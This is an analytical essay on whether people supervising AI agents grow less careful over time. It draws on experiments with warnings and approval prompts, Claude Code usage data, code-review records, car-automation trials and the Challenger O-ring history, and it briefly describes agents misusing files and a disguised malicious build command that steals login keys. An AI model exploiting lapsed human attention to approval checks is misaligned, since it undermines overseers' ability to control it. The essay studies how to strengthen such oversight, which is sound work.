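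Other experiments found the opposite. In the four studies of *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, published in 2017, people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act if they got the opportunity straight away than if they had first engaged in minor corruption. The size of the payoffs did not explain the difference.

One possible reason is that a series of steps gives people several chances to stop. Suppose there are three requests, 80% of the shop owners who receive each one agree to it, and anyone who refuses gets no more. Only 51% will end up with automatic refunds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If 60% would have accepted all three permissions in one package, asking in steps leaves fewer owners with automatic refunds, even though 80% of those who reach the last request accept it. A high acceptance rate at the last step therefore doesn't show that small steps lead more people to accept all the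 permissions.

Neither result is a safe basis for strong conclusions. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, Bartoš used the pattern of 286 test statistics from 99 articles to estimate how many results would replicate. He found a low expected replication rate and signs that many studies had gone unpublished.

### A weaker signal in the amygdala

*The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) used brain scans to test whether a person's reaction to doing something wrong weakens with repetition. Eighty volunteers, 25 of them in a scanner, advised a partner on how much money a jar of pennies held. When exaggerating paid the volunteer at the partner's expense, the exaggerations grew over the course of the experiment. Meanwhile, the response to these lies in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, fell, and a larger fall predicted a larger increase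 in the next lie.

In this study, the opportunities to lie varied at random and the volunteers made their lies bigger on their own, so it doesn't compare gradual with abrupt change. It shows that escalation can happen without anyone proposing the next step, whereas the shop owner's vendor has to ask for it.

Engelmann and Fehr (2016) rule out two mundane explanations for the falling signal. Time in the scanner doesn't account for it, because the signal didn't fall in the same way without dishonesty. The amygdala getting used to the rewards doesn't account for it either, because the payouts varied at random from trial to trial.

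The decline in amygdala activity is harder to interpret. The amygdala responds to many things, so less activity doesn't prove that people felt less guilty. The scans also don't show that the weaker response caused the bigger lies, because both could result from a volunteer's decision to stop worrying. Makin's *Liar, Liar* quotes a call for research with a larger sample that would look at other brain regions involved in emotion.

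Even a perfect replication wouldn't distinguish drift from calibrated trust, because a scanner could detect the same weaker response in an owner who had read 300 good emails and in one who had approved 300 without reading them.

Reeck and Ariely's first experiment suggests that people can also stop deciding case by case. Thirty-six students judged which side of a line had more dots, and earned ten times as much for answering "right" as for answering "left", whether or not the answer was correct. Nineteen eventually switched to giving the better-paid answer on every remaining trial. Their answers took about 0.7 seconds before this switch and 0.4 seconds after it, though practice may explain some of the difference. Ariely also worked on the amygdala study, so this finding is not an independent check on it.

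### When errors become rare

Judgement can also become stricter. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each was blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue. They did this even after a warning and when the researchers paid them not to.

The same thing happened with more serious judgements. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see harmless ones as threats. Scientific American describes another experiment in which people judged mock research proposals that ranged from ethical through ambiguous to unethical. When unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the innocuous ones.

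Suppose an employee reviews all the assistant's emails. At first 10 in every 100 contain a serious error, and he flags those ten. Then an update cuts serious errors to 1 in 100. In the extreme case, his standard shifts so far that he still flags the worst ten, nine of which are now harmless. An owner who counts flags will see no improvement and may refuse an increase in autonomy that the lower error rate justifies. The shifting standard then leads to too little trust, whereas people usually worry that it will lead to too much.

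The effect also works in reverse. Scientific American reports that people's idea of "blue" contracted when blue dots became more common. As an assistant gains permissions, it makes fewer mistakes if it is improving, but it takes more actions that nobody has approved. Its owner might therefore become fussier about the wording of its emails and, over the same months, stop seeing an unreviewed email as a risk. A researcher who measured only her complaints about errors would conclude that she had become stricter.

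These participants had to judge every item, but an owner doesn't have to. Even people who check every item can miss rare ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, much as baggage screeners do. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. When errors are rare, a reviewer may therefore raise more false alarms and still miss more of the real errors.

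### Yes-or-no data

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2025) used climate data to test whether showing gradual change differently makes it easier to notice. Some people saw a town's winter temperatures over the years, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. Both records reflected the same warming trend.

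In experiments with 799 people, those who saw the yes-or-no record of whether a lake froze each winter rated the impact of climate change 0.40 standard deviations higher than the other group did (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the lake record would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The researchers' modelling suggests that the lake record creates the illusion of a sudden shift, because people remember a time when the lake froze most winters and see that it now rarely does.

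A chart might show the share of the shop's emails sent without review rising from 60% to 63% to 67% and alarm nobody. A monthly record of whether the assistant had paid out money without approval would show "no" for three months and then "yes", reminding the owner of the old baseline, which they might otherwise have forgotten.

A drawback of the method is that whoever picks the question decides which change will look sudden. A vendor could just as easily make a slow improvement look like a breakthrough by reporting whether there had been any serious error that month. The participants also only rated the impact of a trend and didn't have to give anything up because of it, so the experiments don't show that an owner who sees the record more clearly will refuse the next permission.

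### An experiment with the email assistant

None of the experiments above involved permissions for an AI system. A new experiment could have people run a simulated shop with an AI assistant for twenty days and keep part of the profit, so that the assistant's mistakes cost them money. Everyone would end up with the same arrangement, in which the assistant writes to colleagues and customers and issues refunds without review.

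The first group would decide whether to let the assistant email colleagues on day 5, email customers on day 10 and issue refunds on day 20. The second group would have an assistant that could only draft emails until day 20, and would then decide on all three permissions together. To keep the groups equally informed, the researchers would give everyone the same daily report of emails sent, errors made and money lost, whether the emails came from their own shop or another.

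A third group would take over a shop whose previous owner had already allowed the assistant to write to colleagues and customers. They would work under those permissions, without having agreed to them, until the refund question on day 20. If they accepted refunds more often than the second group accepted the package, the likely reason would be a shifted standard, because neither group would have agreed to anything before. As in the foot-in-the-door experiments, the researchers would have to count everyone in the first group, including those who refused on day 5.

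The assistant should also make serious errors in 1% of its emails for half of each group and in 5% for the other half. People with calibrated trust would accept less autonomy at the higher rate, whichever route they took. If the first group ended up with automatic refunds more often than the second at both error rates, the steps would have increased acceptance in a way that reliability can't explain. Detecting a difference of 13 percentage points would take about 230 people in each group if roughly half of them accept. Testing whether going step by step also makes people less sensitive to the error rate would take several times as many, though that result may be more important for anyone worried about drift.

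## Experiments on repeated warnings and approval requests

Researchers studied repeated warnings on computers and phones well before AI agents began asking permission to run commands. Like an approval prompt, a security warning interrupts a task, requires one click and usually concerns something harmless.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at such warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further with later showings. It fell more slowly when the warning kept changing its appearance. The experiment lasted a single session, so it couldn't show whether a night's rest restores attention.

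### Five days in a scanner

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. Each person saw 40 different warnings four times a day and rated how serious each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others appeared in four versions, with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. The researchers also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software each day, because a person who is merely tired should respond less to new pictures too.

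People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 spots per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Within a day, the number fell by about 0.25 with each showing, or about 0.76 between the first and the fourth. It rose by 0.37 overnight, so a night without warnings undid about half of the day's habituation, and the rest accumulated. Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline, both within a day and across the week, but didn't increase the overnight recovery.

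The participants had no decisions to make, and they saw 160 warnings in about 15 minutes each day. The results show that, at that pace, attention to warnings fades faster than it recovers, but they don't show whether people make worse decisions as a result.

### Three weeks on people's own phones

To test decisions, the same team had 102 students install apps on their own Android phones for three working weeks. Each weekday the students picked, installed and ranked three of ten unfamiliar apps from an online store. The researchers secretly ran the store, which listed an app's permissions before each installation. Some lists included a risky permission, such as charging the user's credit card or recording from the microphone at any time. The researchers had told the students not to install apps that requested any of four such permissions, and quizzed them to make sure they knew which ones.

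At first the students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warning kept changing refused 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning of the unchanging kind cut the odds of refusal by about 2.7%. The students saw nearly five warnings a day, and 71 of these would lower a refusal rate of 89% to 54%. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, but the estimate is so imprecise that there may have been no recovery at all.

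The students who saw the unchanging warning may have stopped reading the lists, or they may have kept reading and come to think that microphone access was acceptable. Only the second would be a change in their standards, because someone who no longer reads a prompt hasn't judged its content acceptable.

The students' refusal rate started at 87% in both groups, then fell by 32 points with the unchanging warning and by 11 with the changing one, which used variations such as a red background or an animation. About two thirds of the decline therefore depended on what the warning looked like. That points to inattention rather than a change in standards, because a student who no longer minded a permission would accept it however the warning looked. The equal starting rates suggest that the changing warnings didn't work just by looking more alarming.

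A survey at the end also suggests that the students' standards had changed little. They rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones. This is weaker evidence, because the students gave no ratings on the first day for comparison, and they knew that the researchers considered the risky permissions dangerous.

Calibrated trust could explain some of the decline. All the apps were safe, so students who ignored a warning came to no harm and may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups. That is a good argument against learning as the cause of the 21-point gap between the groups, but learning could still explain the 11-point drop in refusals among students who saw the changing warning.

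### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, this one on approval prompts. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

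Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. This refusal rate is more informative than the approval rate in ordinary use, where most commands are harmless and people should approve them. About 17% of testers refused when the dangerous prompt came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, but even with 100 in each, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

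The average may be low because many testers couldn't recognise a dangerous command, or didn't care what happened to an environment that wasn't theirs. Either would produce about the same refusal rate at the fifth prompt as at the sixtieth, so the decline suggests that something about the longer sessions also mattered.

But the decline explains only a small share of the approvals. Late in a session, 95 of every 100 testers approved the dangerous command, and 83 would have done so at the early rate. The long session therefore accounts for at most 12 of the 95 approvals, though habituation could account for more if the testers had already stopped reading such prompts before the study began.

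Habituation explains the decline better than a shifting baseline does. The dangerous command appeared in the same box as all the others, so testers could tell it was unusual only by reading it. A shifting baseline explains the decline poorly because, after fifty approvals of routine commands, a tester's baseline is still routine commands, and a dangerous command differs from that baseline as much at prompt 60 as at prompt 5.

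Refusal rates can be this low simply because people don't notice a change. In an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw a rapid series of identical messages and then one with different text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the proportion who noticed to a third.

Still, Anthropic recorded only clicks, so its data don't distinguish testers who never read the command from those who read it and thought it was fine. Researchers could tell them apart by interrupting testers just after the dangerous prompt to ask what they had approved, then showing the command again and asking whether the agent should run it. Testers who can't remember the command but object when they see it again weren't paying attention, while those who remember it and still approve have a laxer standard.

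Users' inattention affects an agent's autonomy even if the agent's settings never change. An agent that must ask before every command formally has no autonomy, but the requirement hardly limits what it can do if its user approves 95% of dangerous commands.

### Tiredness, haste and who reached the fiftieth prompt

Testers who were tired, or in a hurry to finish and collect their pay, would also refuse fewer commands late in a session. Fatigue and haste would still be reasons to distrust approvals late in a long session, but a tired tester needs rest, whereas a new prompt design might restore attention lost to habituation.

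The decline might have appeared without anyone becoming less careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If the command always came 40 minutes into the session, a careful reader might have seen 20 prompts by then, and someone who approved everything immediately might have seen 60. Testers who had seen more prompts would then refuse less often because they had been careless from the start.

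Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) used a design that deals with both problems in *The Fog of Warnings*. They had 600 people online sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, and click away a routine notice after each one. After either the first picture or the fifteenth, chosen at random, people saw a single security warning or, in some cases, a picture of a yellow duck. If tiredness had slowed people down by the fifteenth picture, they should have been slow to respond to the duck as well.

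After just fourteen routine notices, people paid less attention to a warning they hadn't yet seen in the experiment and were less likely to heed it, especially if it looked like the notices. The researchers concluded that habituation to the notices had carried over to the warning, and that tiredness didn't explain the effect. Habituation is therefore a plausible cause of the decline among Anthropic's testers, though how much of the 12 points it explains is unknown. It might also explain why so many of them approved the dangerous command early on, since they had presumably been clicking through similar boxes for years.

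The rates for ordinary users could be higher or lower. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, which suggests that ordinary users would do worse. But the testers had no code of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that a company wouldn't let them do real damage in a paid study, so a developer working on her own project has more reason to read the prompts.

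Anthropic published the experiment to justify making an automated check the default instead of approval prompts, so it stood to benefit if human reviewers did poorly. The figures may still be right, but this is a good reason to want an independent replication with random positions and a published list of the commands.

### Prompts in plain language

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

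The prompts described each action in plain words, which probably helped. But more than a third of the prompts should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Yan doesn't report whether people became less careful over the 18 actions, so this study can't confirm or contradict the decline that Anthropic found.

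It does suggest that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to more careful answers. Another 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and chose to be asked about most of them. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved the seven unrequested actions 66.8% of the time when prompted, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action.

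Part of this gap arises because people who had ruled out a kind of action never saw prompts about it. But people with standing rules were also more likely to approve the travel insurance and the lounge pass, and 31 of the 35 saw those prompts. They may have felt that setting rules was precaution enough, much as moral licensing would predict, though Yan couldn't determine the reason.

### Saying yes to stop the questions

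Many agents let people click "Always Allow" instead of approving a single request. This approves future requests of the same kind, so it grants the agent more autonomy. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people how they usually handle permission prompts. Thirteen reported using "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

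These are questionnaire answers, and one of the options was "sometimes", so the thirteen may include people who do it only occasionally. With 16 people, the true share could be from about 54% to 96%. When the same people then worked through recorded tasks with an ordinary permission screen, they chose "Always Allow" in 13.3% of decisions, although a researcher was watching over video.

The participants also read four scenarios in which clicking "Always Allow" later let an agent do more than the user intended. In each scenario, most participants had not expected this outcome, and their median concern was 5 out of 5. Their standards had not shifted enough to make the outcome acceptable, but those standards would not have stopped them from clicking "Always Allow".

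The shop owner could therefore give up a lot of control without changing what she considers normal. Suppose she clicks "Always Allow" at the forty-first prompt so she can get back to work. If the permission covers every email the assistant might send, she has granted far more than that one message required.

Narrower permissions reduce this risk. Li and colleagues built a screen that offers limited permissions, such as permission to email only people at one company. Participants using it chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions, and 41.9% of the agent's actions needed no new prompt because an earlier permission covered them. The agent still had to ask whenever an action went beyond the limit.

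Inattention might still shift a person's standard later. A month after that click, the owner may see in her settings that the assistant sends all its email without asking, and treat this as normal when the vendor proposes letting it handle refunds. The longest of these experiments lasted three weeks, and none tested whether a permission people granted without reading it becomes their baseline.

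## Records of how users supervise AI over time

Researchers can use records of everyday use to try the three tests for calibrated trust outside experiments: whether checking falls faster than the drop in errors justifies, whether small steps raise acceptance among equally informed people, and whether acceptance falls when the system gets worse.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic reported how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

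Neglect does not easily explain the rise in interruptions, because people have to notice what the agent is doing before they can interrupt it. A user who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she turns approvals off, interrupting is her main way to stop the agent. Anthropic therefore interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

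The shift to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. If users interrupted at one fixed rate in automatic sessions and another in manual ones, they would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in manual ones for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as the share of automatic sessions grew from 20% to 40%. It seems more likely that experienced users also interrupt more within each kind of session. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

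Many interruptions aren't attempts to catch mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If missing context and corrections made up 32% of interruptions at every level of experience, they would have risen from 1.6% to 2.9% of turns as users gained experience.

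Interrupting an agent also helps only if the damage can still be avoided. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the reports made it clear, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but the harm was at least partly permanent in 40%. The share who notice is probably lower in ordinary use, because people can't report harm they never discover.

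Anthropic's data on its own staff come closer to comparing checking with errors. Between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Whether checking fell faster than errors depends on the starting success rate. Failures fell by 43%, about as much as interventions, if success rose from 30% to 60%, but by only 11% if it rose from 10% to 20%. The comparison is rough in any case, because the intervention figure covers all sessions, while the success rate covers only the hardest tasks.

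A later study of about 400,000 sessions gives some support to calibrated trust. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction from an expert led to about 12 agent actions, compared with 5 for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. So the users who let the agent do more per instruction also had more success with it. However, Claude rated users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

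Calibrated trust should also respond to changes in the software. Anthropic found that the longest turns, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that something besides capability contributed, possibly users' trust. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a software-analytics vendor's data, describes a less steady pattern. The longest turns stayed between 70 and 100 minutes with one Claude model, passed 150 soon after its successor arrived, and settled near 90. Turn length is a poor measure of trust because some long runs were agents waiting for automated tests. Neither dataset isolates a month in which the agent got worse, which would be a better test of calibration.

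### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reported that by mid-2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The February figure of over 40% covered only the most experienced users, so the lower figure doesn't show that autonomy had fallen.

Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate is less informative by itself than in comparison with plans. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People who reject plans this often haven't stopped caring what the agent does, so whatever makes them approve prompts seems specific to prompts, as habituation would be.

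But people may reject a plan because they want to change part of it, and plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. The gap shows inattention only if users approve commands they should refuse. In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most people approved one such command, but these usage figures can't show how often that happens in real work.

Users may also learn very little from reading a prompt. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks to build a program containing a malicious component. The prompt shows an ordinary build command, but the component secretly reads the user's login key and changes the user's settings. If prompts often leave out what matters, it is reasonable for users to approve them quickly.

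Many users go further and write rules so that the agent needn't ask. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Only 5% had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything the user can. Some of these users may have understood this, but the rest, as with "Always Allow", gave the agent much more freedom than they realized.

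### Four hundred code reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people who review AI-written code. An agent proposes a change to a software project by opening a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. The researchers used about seven months of reviews from public projects on GitHub. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents and sorted their 11,429 reviews into ten bands by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

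| Measure | Least experienced band | Most experienced band |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Such bands can mislead if people who did unusually many reviews dominate the last one. The researchers therefore also compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. This gap is smaller partly because each half includes reviews from the middle of the period. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, and 28% approved less often.

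Yu and colleagues then tested some simpler explanations. When they estimated the effects of experience and calendar date together, experience accounted for the rise and the date contributed little. The pull requests didn't get shorter. Reviewers also hadn't become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The approval rate for agents' code was 7 percentage points below the rate for human code in January and about 10 points above it by June.

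The comparison with human code could mislead if project leaders increasingly gave easy tasks to agents and kept hard ones for people. Approval would then rise for agents and fall for humans without any reviewer changing standards. The steady length of the agents' pull requests is only weak evidence against this, because a short change can be difficult. Even if reviewers do treat the two kinds of code differently, the cause could be habituation or calibrated trust, since either could apply to agents alone.

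The paper considers three interpretations: reviewers may have learned that the code was good, been overworked, or become habituated and stopped inspecting it closely. Some evidence points to overwork. The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, presumably because reviewers had longer queues. But longer waits weren't reliably associated with approval.

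Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation because comments fell by 22%. They argue that reviewers with calibrated trust would approve more but inspect the code as thoroughly as before. That doesn't follow, because a reviewer can be right to look less closely once errors become rare enough, just as the shop owner was right to stop reading emails.

The number of comments is also a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. In the extreme case where people never comment on changes they approve, the least experienced band would have 1.40 comments for each review that withheld approval (1.01 ÷ 0.721), and the most experienced band would have 1.37 (0.79 ÷ 0.576). Nearly all of the 22% drop in comments would then reflect the higher approval rate. The same calculation for words leaves a decline of about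 9%, from 25.8 to 23.4, so effort may have fallen somewhat, but far less than the raw figures suggest. The researchers also found that the people whose approval rose most cut their comments most, which their higher approval rates would also explain.

The study's biggest gap is that it has no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. All four of the agents they analysed separately received updates in 2025, so the quality of the agents' code may have changed. If the share of acceptable changes rose from 28% to 42%, the rise in approvals matched the improvement. If it stayed at 28%, reviewers were by the end approving at least 14 bad changes in every 100 they reviewed. Experts could settle this by grading a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing their dates. If the grades showed that an update had made one agent worse, researchers could also check whether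 its approval rate fell. The equal-information comparison would need a new experiment, because all 400 reviewers gained experience with agents one pull request at a time.

### What practitioners notice about themselves

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. With a sample this size, the true share among similar people could be from 25% to 43%.

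One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, which sounds like habituation. Another had three hours to finish a job and said he wouldn't read anything and would just test the result. That has more to do with his deadline than with drift or trust.

Other answers sound more like calibrated trust. In the survey, 31.8% of respondents said they step back after an agent has performed reliably several times. But several successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails one task in ten will complete five in a row 59% of the time. Someone who relaxes after five successes may therefore trust the agent too much, even though they are responding to its performance.

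People also reported paying more attention to requests that could do more damage. More than three quarters said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrator access. Such limits don't fit a baseline that simply follows the current level of autonomy, but they may be less firm in practice. Someone who would never let an agent see personal files may have written a rule that allows every Python program, including one that opens those files.

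Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether these limits have moved. Asking people to remember is an unreliable substitute, because those who have forgotten how carefully they used to read won't report a decline. Salerno and colleagues think the 33.6% is probably too low. They also didn't measure how well the respondents' agents performed, so they can't compare checking with errors or test what people do when an agent gets worse.

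### A month with Pilot Assist

Trials of partly automated cars, which began years before coding agents became common, recorded people's behaviour directly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a four-week study. Ten of the volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which controls speed and following distance and keeps the car in its lane. The driver is still supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over.

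IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month, these drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures correct the original ones, which were more than twice and 12 times and appear in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). Neither set of ratios shows how much of the journey people spent with their hands off the wheel. If it was 0.1% at the start, for example, a 17-fold increase would bring it to 1.7%. With ten drivers, one or two people could also account for much of the increase.

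The same drivers could use adaptive cruise control alone, which controls speed and distance but not steering. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* reports that, as the study progressed, they were no more disengaged with cruise control than when driving manually. If they had only got used to the recording equipment, they should have become more disengaged in every mode. The increase in disengagement therefore seems to come from automated steering, or from the occasions when drivers chose to use it.

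A month of driving probably doesn't justify this much less attention. Pilot Assist presumably didn't become much more reliable in that time, so checking probably fell faster than errors. The drivers did learn more about the system, and some may have been too cautious at first. But a driver who covered 1,000 miles without a dangerous failure could be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once every 330 miles or so, which is nowhere near safe enough for looking at a phone. Drivers also learn from minor lapses, such as the car wandering within its lane, which gives them somewhat more evidence than this calculation includes. Even so, calibrated trust explains the drivers' behavior less well than it explains the coding data.

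As with unread approval prompts, the system faced less supervision although nobody had changed what it was allowed to do.

IIHS later extended the research to 29 Volvo drivers in three groups. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compared the first two weeks with the last two, looking for distracting activities and for times when both hands were off the wheel. Ionescu (2024), in *IIHS*, reports that people were distracted more than 30% of the time they used Pilot Assist. A companion study looked at Tesla's Autopilot, which uses a sensor in the steering wheel to check for the driver's hands. People learned to satisfy the sensor without otherwise changing what they did.

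These drivers had learned the least they could do to make a reminder stop. This differs from habituation, which would have led them to ignore the reminders. Users can likewise click "approve" just to dismiss a prompt, so a company that measured attention by how promptly users responded would give high scores to people who never read the prompts.

### The people who stayed

Much of the rise in automatic approval could be a selection effect, in which users who trust the agent are more likely to keep using it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new Claude Code users always let the agent run by itself, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes. If the first group is about 2.7 times as likely to stay, so that 8 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 are still using it at 750 sessions, the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%.

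This is plausible, because approving every command is tedious and people who dislike it may give up. The users at 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users. Anthropic's figures, published on 18 February 2026, cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic could check this by looking at the first 50 sessions of only those accounts that reached 750. If these users already approved everything automatically in 40% of those early sessions, their behavior didn't change with experience. If the figure was 20%, it did change, but the check wouldn't show why. Part of the reason may be that the software asks for approval by default, and some people who always wanted automatic approval take a while to find the setting.

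The code-review study handles this problem better because it compares reviewers with themselves, so people who were always trusting can't produce a rise. But the 400 reviewers were only 16% of the 2,494 people in the dataset, and they don't include anyone who gave up on agents' code after a few bad experiences. Salerno and colleagues likewise recruited people who use agents, which leaves out those who tried them and stopped.

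Selection works differently in the driving trials, where volunteers had a car for four weeks but decided when to switch on Pilot Assist. If they increasingly saved it for empty roads or for times when they wanted to use their phones, distraction while it was on would rise even if Pilot Assist didn't make anyone less careful. To rule this out, researchers would have to choose at random which trips people drove with the system on.

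A recent change to Claude Code could provide a better comparison than any of these records. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on several plans in a mode where an automated check replaces most approval prompts. People who joined in July had approved commands one at a time for weeks, while people who joined in September could start by giving Claude much more autonomy. Researchers could compare how often each group later bypasses the checks altogether, after the same number of sessions and with similar error rates. If the July group does so more often, the gradual increase in autonomy may be the reason, although weeks of irritating prompts could have the same effect.

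## Case evidence from AI developers

Users can grant only the permissions a developer has built, and the developer also chooses the defaults. If the developer's standards drift, the change can reach all its users at once. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for an organisation's gradual acceptance of departures from its own safety standard because none has yet caused a disaster. She introduced it in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

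### Acceptable damage at NASA

Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup. NASA and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. When it did, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

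The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a primary ring eroded 0.053 inches deep. After two more rings eroded in February 1984, Thiokol cited a calculation that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. In January 1985, gas got past the primary rings in two of the boosters' main joints. Thiokol concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable".

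On a flight that April, a primary ring in another kind of joint never sealed, and only the backup held. The primary ring lost 0.171 inches of material, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to stop flights until someone had solved the problem or shown that it wouldn't recur. He waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

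Each time, officials acknowledged a sign of danger, reviewed it and accepted the risk before the next launch. They compared new damage with the damage accepted in the previous review, although the original standard allowed none. Mulloy told the commission that he checked whether the latest observations were within "our experience base", which expanded each time a ring was damaged.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the damage didn't cause more alarm. A bad flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They saw damage beyond the accepted limits as a freak event. When damage became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

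Habituation doesn't explain this well, because the engineers examined the burned O-rings closely and thought they were learning. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that nobody was playing "Russian roulette", and that engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people it was safe to fly. NASA did ground the shuttle for problems it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

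But the successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, and calibrated trust would have required something stronger. Twenty-four flights without a disaster rule out only a disaster rate above about 12% per flight, with 95% confidence. They were even weaker evidence about Challenger's last launch, when the joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

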